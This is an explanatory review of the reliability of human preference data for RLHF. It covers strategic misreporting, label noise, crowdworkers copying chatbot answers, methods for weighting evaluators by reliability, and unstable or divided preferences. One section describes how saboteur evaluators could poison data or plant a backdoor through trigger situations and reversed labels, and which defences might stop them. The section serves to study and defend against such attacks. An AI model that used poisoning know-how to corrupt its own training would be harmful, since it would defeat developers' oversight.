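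Requiring complete honesty also reduces the benefit a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k evaluators, any strategyproof method will in the worst case give them at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, which is 2.5% for a team of 40. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which here implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed evaluator or always choose between the same two options. Following one evaluator gives a very poor result if everyone else wants the opposite. The limit doesn't apply to the formality example because its options lie on a single scale and each person prefers results closer to their own ideal.

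To use the median in RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward function for each evaluator and take the median weight for each feature of a reply. They then train for the worst case within the remaining statistical uncertainty. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the possible policies, their limits are:

gain from lying ≤ √(d/n)

loss compared with the best policy ≤ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

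Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each evaluator. Some incentive to lie always remains, but collecting four times as many comparisons from each evaluator halves the limit on what lying can gain. Adding evaluators reduces the first part of the loss and increases the second. If the number of evaluators, k, doubles, keeping the second part constant takes four times as many comparisons from each evaluator, or eight times as many in total. These figures come from an upper limit, so the real requirement may be lower.

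The guarantee assumes that each evaluator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the policy can change any feature without affecting the others. The second assumption seldom holds for real replies, since adding detail usually adds length. The method also needs enough comparisons from each person to fit that person's reward function, which might be feasible with a hired team but not with users who vote once or twice.

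In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. They use rules that count only which side each person takes on each question, so people gain nothing by exaggerating. One such rule answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. In theory, its loss has no upper limit, because a majority with weak preferences can override a few people with very strong ones. On four real datasets, including 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot replies, the loss was limited because such extreme conflicts did not arise.

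According to the same analysis, ordinary RLHF approaches this kind of rule if evaluators choose without random error and the training questions resemble those the model will face. This seems to conflict with the Borda example because the two make different assumptions about how the trained model picks a reply. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume it chooses between two replies roughly in proportion to the votes, so a false vote for C over A hurts the liar whenever that choice comes up. In the Borda example only the top reply matters, so the lie does the liar no harm. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards its highest-scoring replies, so the guarantee may not hold after the last step of training.

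### Separate roles, repeated labels and audits

Having one person write the prompt and another judge the replies would make a backdoor much harder to plant, because a lone saboteur could supply the unusual situation or the false label, but not both. Rando and Tramèr suggest this in a footnote, and say that Anthropic did not explore it because one evaluator per prompt had given good results. Dividing the work this way would not stop an insider who reverses labels later, or an attacker who adds comparisons to a public dataset. It also doesn't suit users' votes, unless the company sends users' prompts to paid evaluators to judge again.

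Having several people judge each pair of responses would help against false judgments of any kind. Suppose 5% of evaluators are saboteurs, and the majority vote of three randomly chosen evaluators decides each pair. Saboteurs would be the majority on only about 0.7% of pairs, but collection would cost three times as much. The protection is weaker when honest people disagree. OpenAI's screened evaluators for InstructGPT agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, two honest evaluators would disagree on about a quarter of the pairs they judged with a saboteur, and the saboteur would have the deciding vote.

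Auditing each evaluator separately can reveal false feedback that a test of the whole dataset would miss. At the same agreement rate, an honest evaluator would disagree with a second opinion on 27% of pairs, and one who reversed every label would disagree on 73%. Rechecking about 20 labels would usually be enough to tell them apart. An evaluator who reversed one label in ten would disagree on about 32%, and distinguishing that from chance would take several hundred rechecked labels, though statistical estimates of each evaluator's reliability might reduce the number. If that evaluator supplied 5% of the data, they would corrupt 0.5% of the dataset. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, that was enough to damage the reward model, but changing the policy took much more.

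Automatic filtering looks less promising. Wang and colleagues discarded the 5% of training examples that their reward model fitted worst. The share of prompts with longer replies fell from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful replies rose from 9.9% to 12%. Baumgärtner and colleagues found poisoned comparisons hard to detect because they closely resembled honest ones. They recommend getting the reward model's data from a different source than the examples the language model imitates, so that one poisoned dataset cannot corrupt both.

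Casper and colleagues classify poisoning as a tractable problem. That classification is reasonable for hired evaluators, although none of these studies tests role separation, repeated labels or audits against an attacker who expects them. It is much harder to defend for users' votes, because a company cannot choose its users the way it chooses contractors.

Selecting and checking evaluators more carefully would do little to prevent exaggeration. Someone who exaggerates sincere opinions could pass a screening test, and auditors would struggle to tell them from an honest dissenter. Contractors who will never use the product have little reason to exaggerate, but people recruited to represent a group have more, so widening the pool to be representative could make strategic answers more common.

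## Mistakes from haste, inattention and undisclosed chatbot use

Evaluators can give wrong answers without any motive to do so. After comparing dozens of pairs of replies, an evaluator may skip the last paragraph of a reply, click the wrong end of the scale, or paste both replies into a chatbot and copy its choice. Researchers call such errors label noise when the evaluator would have answered differently if they had been careful. Developers rarely know the right answers, so they usually estimate the noise from how often evaluators agree with each other.

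### What the agreement rates imply

Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three early RLHF projects. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and two equally accurate evaluators make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each has accuracy a:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 63% then implies that about 25% of labels are wrong, and agreement of 77% implies that about 13% are.

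However, the range mixes different measurements. The 63% in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the workers' accuracy would be 63% rather than 75%. But researchers' judgments may not be a reliable standard. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's evaluators agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

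The assumption of one right answer is also doubtful. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a pair of summaries that split 22 evaluators 11 to 11, and another on which the vote was unanimous. If everyone had a 75% chance of being right on every pair, 22 people would split evenly on fewer than 1% of pairs. Gooding and Mansoor chose these examples for contrast, so they don't show how common either case is, but a single accuracy figure describes neither. Agreement of 77% could arise without any carelessness if 54% of pairs were obvious to everyone and the other 46% were toss-ups.

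OpenAI's summary data allow a rough test of that possibility. In part of the training data, a single evaluator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three evaluators did so 77% of the time. Extra votes would not help if every pair were either obvious or a toss-up, so the increase rules that out. The simple model of independent errors predicts a rise to 78%, very close to the observed figure. But a lasting difference of taste that split people 83 to 17 on every pair would produce the same figures, so the test cannot separate mistakes from disagreement.

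Evaluators' mistakes are not always independent. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators looking for text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive replies. Two evaluators who make the same mistake count as agreeing, so shared errors make a dataset look more accurate than it is. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and between 65% and 80% of the time on others. Discussion can raise agreement either by correcting misreadings or by spreading them.

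### How random mistakes change the reward

Suppose careful evaluators would prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is 2.20. If carelessness reverses 20% of the labels at random, the recorded share for A becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the fitted gap falls to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B, but by less than half the correct gap.

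| Careful preference for A | Proper gap | Recorded preference with 20% reversed | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Replies stay in the same order as long as mistakes reverse fewer than half the labels, but large gaps between their rewards shrink more than small ones. With 20% of labels reversed, no gap can exceed 1.39, however strongly careful evaluators would prefer one reply. A disastrous reply therefore scores only slightly worse than a rather bad one, so training does less to discourage it. Doubling all the rewards would not restore the right proportions.

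Random mistakes also make data more expensive. A 60% preference is ten points above an even split, but the recorded 56% is only six points above. Detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many labels, so a developer with enough money can largely make up for random carelessness by buying more.

Buying more labels does not remove an error that evaluators share. Suppose reply A is correct and reply B reads better but has a serious error in its last paragraph, which 70% of hurried evaluators miss. The reward model will learn to score B 0.85 higher than A. A majority vote picks B 78% of the time with three such evaluators and 92% of the time with eleven. Only different working conditions or different evaluators could correct the label.

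### A second look at Anthropic's labels

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", options the original evaluators did not have. By majority vote, they reversed the original label on 25% of pairs and judged both replies bad on another 25%.

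The original choice therefore won on at most half the pairs. Where the three picked a winner, they overturned the original label at least a third of the time, roughly as expected from the 63% agreement Anthropic's own researchers found. Neither group of researchers had known correct labels to check against. The three in Yeh's laboratory agreed only moderately with each other (Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and with 160 pairs, each 25% figure could easily be seven points too high or too low.

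Yeh and colleagues then read the three annotators' notes and sorted the causes of unreliable labels into six groups.

| Source of unreliability | Example | Share of low-agreement pairs | Share of "both are bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | A user wants more ideas for dates, and the chosen reply offers only to design a board game | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective request with little context | A user whose tastes are unknown asks what to see in San Diego | 28% | 0% |
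| Different criteria | One reply answers quickly, and the other asks a clarifying question | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | One person finds a weak reply useless, and another finds it slightly helpful | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both replies | Both replies help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both replies | Both replies miss the point of a joke | 4% | 36% |

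The percentages leave out the pairs on which the three annotators reversed the original label, where most plain mistakes would appear, so the first row doesn't show that evaluators rarely make them. The study therefore gives no estimate of how much of the 25% came from carelessness. Subjective requests, different criteria and different thresholds would also cause attentive evaluators to disagree.

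The form is partly responsible for the problems in the last two rows. An evaluator who must choose between two sets of burglary tips can only pick at random or rely on a trivial difference, and the choice is then used to train the reward model like any other preference. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding the two extra options, which would take very little effort.

### Pay, time limits and monitoring

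Evaluators who are paid per task earn more if they hurry. At $1 a comparison, spending five minutes on each earns $12 an hour, while spending two minutes earns $30. Casper and colleagues warn that this gives evaluators an incentive to cut corners, and that the work can be mentally and sometimes emotionally demanding. A time limit can also rush people who would rather be careful. Reading two 600-word replies takes about five minutes at an ordinary pace, so most evaluators with a four-minute limit will have to skim.

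Workers' accounts, including complaints of inadequate training in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, support these reasons to expect errors. The accounts are good evidence of how the job feels, but they do not measure how many labels workers got wrong, or how many of those errors better training, slower work or less surveillance would have prevented.

Comparing projects doesn't show whether hourly or per-task pay produces better labels either. OpenAI paid its summary evaluators by the hour and found 77% agreement with its researchers. Anthropic got most of its comparisons from people paid by the task and found 63% agreement. But judging a summary differs from judging an open conversation. Anthropic also chose its workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. An experiment would have to randomly assign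 evaluators to hourly or per-task pay, give them the same pairs, and recheck their answers.

Attention checks, simple questions that catch people who are not reading, are a partial safeguard at best. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used them with 468 paid participants recruited through the site Prolific, but the participants' scores for chatbot replies still agreed only weakly with one another (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers suggested that limited knowledge or time might explain why participants' judgments differed from an AI judge's, but they did not test either explanation.

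Monitoring could discourage careless work or push people to look busy instead of thinking. The closest evidence is from a Prolific experiment with 720 workers, in which those who knew that researchers track chatbot use were no less likely to use a chatbot.

### Passing the work to a chatbot

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones written before ChatGPT existed, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It flagged 46% of them as synthetic at an ordinary threshold and 33% at a much stricter one. It flagged none of the five summaries typed without any pasting, which suggests few false alarms, but the sample was tiny.

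A larger follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found chatbot use in about a third of 168 summaries. The researchers then tested deterrents on the 720 workers mentioned above. With no restrictions, an estimated 28% of summaries were synthetic. This fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a chatbot and showed the abstract as an image so that its text could not be copied. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made no clear difference.

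Asking workers whether they had used a chatbot was an unreliable way to detect it. The researchers identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used one, based on impossibly fast completion times or stray text pasted from ChatGPT's website, and only 11 of them admitted it. The synthetic summaries were better in one respect, keeping 40% of the abstracts' key terms against 31% for the others, but they were also much more similar to one another.

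Newer evidence suggests a smaller problem. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), which examined workers' exchanges with ChatGPT, concludes that assisted submissions are rare but that researchers routinely approve them for payment. It confirmed 61 assisted submissions to tasks that explicitly prohibited AI, although that sample cannot show how common such breaches are. These findings are compatible with those of Veselovsky and colleagues, who deliberately picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. For RLHF, the concentration of chatbot use among a few workers may matter more than its rarity, because a few fast evaluators can supply most of a dataset and a chatbot makes an evaluator faster.

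None of these studies measured chatbot use in preference labelling, where it would be harder to detect because a click on A or B has no prose style for a classifier to recognise. A developer who receives labels copied from a chatbot unknowingly pays the price of human feedback for AI feedback. Two evaluators who consult the same chatbot will also nearly always agree, even when the chatbot is wrong, so they will score very highly on an agreement check.

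People may adopt a chatbot's answers even when they intend to judge for themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The resulting themes overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked unaided and by 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions.

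GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. Unaided participants spent 54 seconds on each quotation in the main dataset, and those who saw suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, though some of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. Participants with suggestions felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so inattention probably doesn't explain why they accepted the suggestions so readily.

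The effect on apparent quality was large. With highlighted suggestions, all five people's labels matched the model's 38% of the time, up from 8%. When GPT-4's labels were shown as text, the theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 19 quotations instead of 4, which could change what an analyst concluded about the community. The effect could be weaker or stronger when people choose between two replies. Still, a developer who shows evaluators an AI verdict to speed them up should not treat the resulting agreement as independent confirmation.

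### Detecting copied labels without known answers

A developer can look for copied answers by asking a chatbot to label the same pairs. Flagging everyone who agrees with the chatbot would be unfair, because honest evaluators often do too. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead check whether an evaluator's answers contain any information that the chatbot's answers do not.

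Among the pairs where the chatbot picked A, other people might also pick A 70% of the time. An evaluator who copied the chatbot would answer A every time, and so would agree with a colleague's answer 70% of the time, whether the colleague was judging the same pair or an unrelated one from this group. The evaluator's score is the difference between those two rates, which here is zero. Honest evaluators notice some of the chatbot's mistakes, so they might agree with each other 75% of the time on the same pair and 58% of the time on unrelated pairs, for a score of 17 percentage points. Someone who clicks at random also scores about zero.

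Zhang and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four human judgments each. They replaced some evaluators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. When they drew one real evaluator and one cheat, the real one scored higher about 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Real cheats may be harder to catch than the simulated ones, because they may use a different chatbot from the developer's. The method works much less well in that case, since one model's labels do not fully account for the similarities among another's. It also does not guard against someone who forms an opinion first and then blends it with the chatbot's. An 85% success rate would justify rechecking the lowest scorers' work, but not dismissing the workers.

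### Estimating each evaluator's reliability

When several people judge each pair, a developer can estimate how reliable each evaluator is from the votes alone. The procedure starts with a provisional answer for each pair, such as the majority vote, and measures how often each evaluator matches it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to evaluators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

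Weighting votes by each evaluator's accuracy can overrule a majority. Suppose an evaluator who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. The first vote multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The other two multiply the odds of B by 1.5 each, or 2.25 together. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 that A is the better answer.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chatbot training with a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). For each evaluator, RGPO estimates the chance of each answer (A, B or "tie") given each possible true preference. It drops the pairs it classifies as ties, then trains the model directly on the remaining preferences, giving less weight to pairs on which reliable evaluators disagree. An evenly split pair still keeps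 at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

On MultiPref, RGPO treated 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a simple combination of votes. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the remaining pairs and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Its win rate against a GPT-4 model rose from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6% with RGPO. When they removed the reliability estimates and kept only the weighting, the win rate fell to 42.5%, so the gain depended on the estimates. With Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger starting model, the win rate was lower with RGPO (77.1%) than with ordinary DPO (78.2%).

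The method has to assume that each pair has a true preference, even if that preference is a tie. An evaluator with sincere but unusual tastes will therefore look unreliable, and the model will learn less from them. On MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mostly to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. The other dataset, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, did not identify its evaluators, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each judgment in the record as a stand-in, which may group together the work of different people. They tested only small models, with up to 8 billion parameters.

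Undisclosed chatbot use is a more serious threat to this approach. Evaluators who copy the same chatbot agree with each other, so the procedure can wrongly rate them as reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested the standard version of the procedure on MultiPref, the dataset on which RGPO did well. It ranked a real evaluator above a simulated cheat only 68% of the time, and its performance fell sharply as the number of chatbot users grew. It seems sensible to run Zhang and colleagues' copying test first and estimate reliability afterwards, though neither team tried this.

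Developers can also check evaluators against pairs with trusted answers, which doesn't depend on colleagues' votes. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, Scale AI collected comparisons on which several trusted evaluators agreed and mixed them into everyone's work to score each person. Such pairs are likely to be easier than average, so an evaluator who uses a chatbot may also pass them. At first, evaluators could not tell the test pairs from the real ones. As training changed the model's writing, the old test pairs began to stand out, so a developer who uses this method has to keep making new ones.

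## Unstable preferences and real disagreement

The checks in the previous section look for answers that an evaluator would have changed with more care, so they assume that a careful answer exists. But someone can read two replies closely, choose one, and choose the other a week later because they had no settled view either time. Two attentive people can also disagree permanently because they want different things. A researcher who sees only a click on reply A can't tell which of these situations produced it.

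### What an attentive answer can mean

Survey researchers have studied this problem for sixty years. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply that research to RLHF in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. An attentive evaluator's answer can reflect at least four things.

The evaluator may have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no view but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. An evaluator asked to score "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" may also have no view, since few people have opinions about how good a greeting is.

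An evaluator may also form an opinion on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The score probably depended on whether the answer first struck the person as balanced or evasive.

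Evaluators may interpret the same question differently. If a form asks which reply is more helpful, one evaluator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. If each answers consistently, asking them again would not reveal that they interpreted the question differently.

Finally, the evaluator may have a settled preference that a model could learn. For example, they may prefer the shorter of two good answers today, next month and when the instruction is worded differently.

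These cases overlap. An opinion formed on the spot still contains some information, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on.

### How often people contradict themselves

To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, which contains scores for chatbot replies, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States each rated how harmful the same 150 requests to a chatbot were.

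The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. They paired prompts whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
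|---|---|---|
| Pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median evaluator's own rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. The researchers matched prompts rather than replies, so a pair could contain two different replies to one question, and scoring a good reply above a bad one is not inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply. The median rate of 56% seems to come from a much larger pool, because the same paper includes a robustness check on about 44,000 PRISM pairs, 55% of which differ by 15 points or more.

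In PluriHarms, the 673 observations came from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought that in four of those pairs one request was more harmful. The other three pairs are a better test, and on those, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

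A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and evaluators may not have agreed. On average they scored the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, so many of them may have seen a real difference. For a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of evaluators gave scores more than 30 points apart.

The threshold of fifteen points is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If those shifts followed a bell curve, about a third would exceed one standard deviation, however large or small it was. The size of the typical shift is therefore more informative than the share of pairs above the threshold.

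Most RLHF data consists of comparisons, and one reply's score can shift without changing which reply wins. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Answers of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had answered "much better". Ten people are too few to estimate how often people change their answers, but the result suggests that asking people how strongly they prefer a reply could help identify unstable answers with almost no extra effort.

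### The "Hello" ratings and the charge of inattention

The clearest evidence in Ghafouri and colleagues' study comes from 44 PRISM pairs in which the same person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One evaluator rated the same "Hello" exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers read each case and judged what the inconsistency most likely reflected.

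| Judgment | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | The answer about Kanye West, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 91 and 50 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

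All 44 pairs were included because their scores differed, so the table does not show that 57% of ratings reflect no opinion. It also does not measure how often people scored an exact repeat consistently. It cannot show whether people understood a question differently, because that would require comparing one person with another.

The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They put all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and other generic exchanges under "no opinion". This fits their theory but only weakly supports it, because they used generic content as one sign of a non-attitude.

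Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among evaluators who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently. They add that inconsistency varied with the wording and the type of content, which random lapses would not explain. Age, education, politics and psychological traits did little to predict who was inconsistent, and the evaluators did not divide into a careful group and a careless one.

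This is a reasonable argument that inattention is not the whole explanation, but attention can also vary with content. Someone who reads a political argument carefully may barely glance at a greeting, and a person who passes an attention check can still misplace a slider. The researchers attribute a few of the 44 cases to careless reading. Asking evaluators to explain both scores would help separate the causes. An evaluator who misread a reply could correct the score, while one with no opinion would have no reason to prefer either number.

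### Harm labels that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that unstable judgments could change what a model learns about harm. For another measure of inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. The more consistent half of the evaluators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did.

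The researchers then repeatedly drew five evaluators for each request and called the request harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint. They report that removing the inconsistent evaluators flips the majority label on 18.6% of requests. However, in their appendix, 17 of 150 labels flipped when they kept only the more consistent half of the evaluators, and 11 flipped when they kept only the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine two separate tests. If so, removing the inconsistent evaluators flips about 11% of the labels.

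The people who were removed also may not have had unstable views. Requests on one theme can range from mild to clearly dangerous. An evaluator who rates a mild request about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 95 varies more within the theme, and has a lower average, than an evaluator who rates both 90. The link between consistency and severity may therefore partly reflect how finely people distinguish between requests.

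Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, whose labels flip easily. Removing a random half of the evaluators would probably flip some labels too. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering improves a trained model. Their result shows that the choice of evaluators can change a harm label, but it does not show which label is better.

### How majority labels erase disagreement

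Even if every evaluator had a settled preference, training on majority labels could misrepresent them. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and a developer collects votes on many similar pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for the short answer should be 0.41 higher than the reward for the long one.

| Label for each pair | Share of labels favouring short answers | Fitted gap |
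|---|---|---|
| One person's vote | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of 5 people | 68% | 0.77 |
| Majority of 101 people | 98% | 3.9 |

A majority vote makes labels more accurate when annotators' errors are random. When annotators disagree because their preferences differ, it makes a divided population look almost unanimous, and collecting more votes per pair makes the distortion worse.

Keeping every vote avoids the exaggeration, but a gap of 0.41 could still mean either that everyone slightly prefers short answers or that two groups have strong and opposite preferences. In both cases the reward model scores short answers higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards them for every user. Casper and colleagues classed this problem as fundamental.

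Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to measure how often evaluators disagree. They counted a pair of replies as divided if evaluators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

Ordinary reward models did not detect these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models and tested whether a smaller gap between the rewards for two responses could distinguish a pair that divided people from one on which they agreed. This method picked the divided pair only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every vote instead of the majority label did not help. An AI judge named a winner about as often on the divided MultiPref pairs (74%) as on the pairs with high agreement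 (73%).

### Why evaluators disagree

Three of the researchers then read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out some less common causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
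| Format | Two ways of organising a comparison of hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | A user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and one reply describes a server while the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Literary taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | A simpler or a more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
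| Two styles of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Error in a reply | The wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes by reading the replies, and they agreed only moderately with each other on how to classify them. They also did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so we can't tell whether an evaluator who chose the 53-word answer about necklaces always likes brevity or was tired of long answers that afternoon. The study is good evidence that disagreement has understandable causes, but weaker evidence that each person's view is stable.

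### What "hidden consensus" measures

*Hidden Consensus*, the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, measures which of three replies people find acceptable, not which one they prefer. The researchers illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Both dates could be acceptable, but a single-winner rule keeps only one.

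The rule also changed how much support each reply seemed to have. Reply C won on only 14 of the 107 prompts, while A won on 57 and B on 36. Yet at least two of the three evaluators accepted C on 73 prompts, close to the totals for A (79) and B (80). On one prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three evaluators accepted a practical answer about corporate custom. The single-winner rule would discard another answer that two of them also accepted, about the tension between national identity and the language of business.

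These results are better evidence about the rule than about the people. Participants accepted more than one reply 70% of the time, which shows tolerance rather than disagreement. Someone who accepts both A and C may still firmly prefer A. Replies tied for the highest acceptance on 44 prompts, so A's apparent lead may also depend partly on how the researchers broke ties. Nobody judged the same prompt twice, so the study cannot show how many people hold stable and conflicting views.

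### Matching the response to the case

Developers can discard doubtful answers, keep the distribution of answers, model groups or individuals separately, or rewrite the question. The best choice depends on why the answers vary. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation from random variation because a model can learn only from the systematic kind.

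| What the answer reflects | How a developer could recognise it | Suitable response | Risk of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | The same person answers exact repeats very differently | Discard the answer or stop asking the question | A personalised model learns from chance |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Answers change with wording or context | Rewrite the question, or keep the distribution and give it less weight | Discarding removes weak but real preferences |
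| Different understandings of the question | People answer consistently, but interviews reveal different criteria | Rewrite the question | Group models mistake unclear wording for different values |
| Settled preference | Answers stay the same across time and wording | Keep the distribution, or model groups or individuals | Majority labels or discarding silence the minority |

Developers who discard data usually look for disagreement between people. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Huang and colleagues' RGPO method gives such pairs less weight. Both approaches can suppress stable differences of taste along with answers that reflect no opinion. Discarding answers when people contradict themselves would be safer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of each evaluator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their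 example, this adds 500 judgments and $250 to a project with a $5,000 budget. Estimating one person's consistency would take at least 15 to 20 repeated items.

Keeping the distribution of judgments is better suited to settled disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict an average reward and a spread for each reply. On MultiPref, it picked the pair that divided annotators about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary model trained on majority labels, and it predicted individual votes equally well. The improvement is modest, but a developer could use the spread to find requests where the chatbot should ask what the user wants or offer two versions. The spread cannot distinguish people with different settled tastes from people who each waver, so it works best after checking whether people repeat their answers. It also doesn't determine which reply the chatbot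 should send.

Modelling groups separately helps only if group membership predicts preferences. In PluriHarms, evaluators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% after Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%. A reward model for each demographic group would therefore miss most of the differences between individuals, which is consistent with the low agreement Ali and colleagues found within groups.

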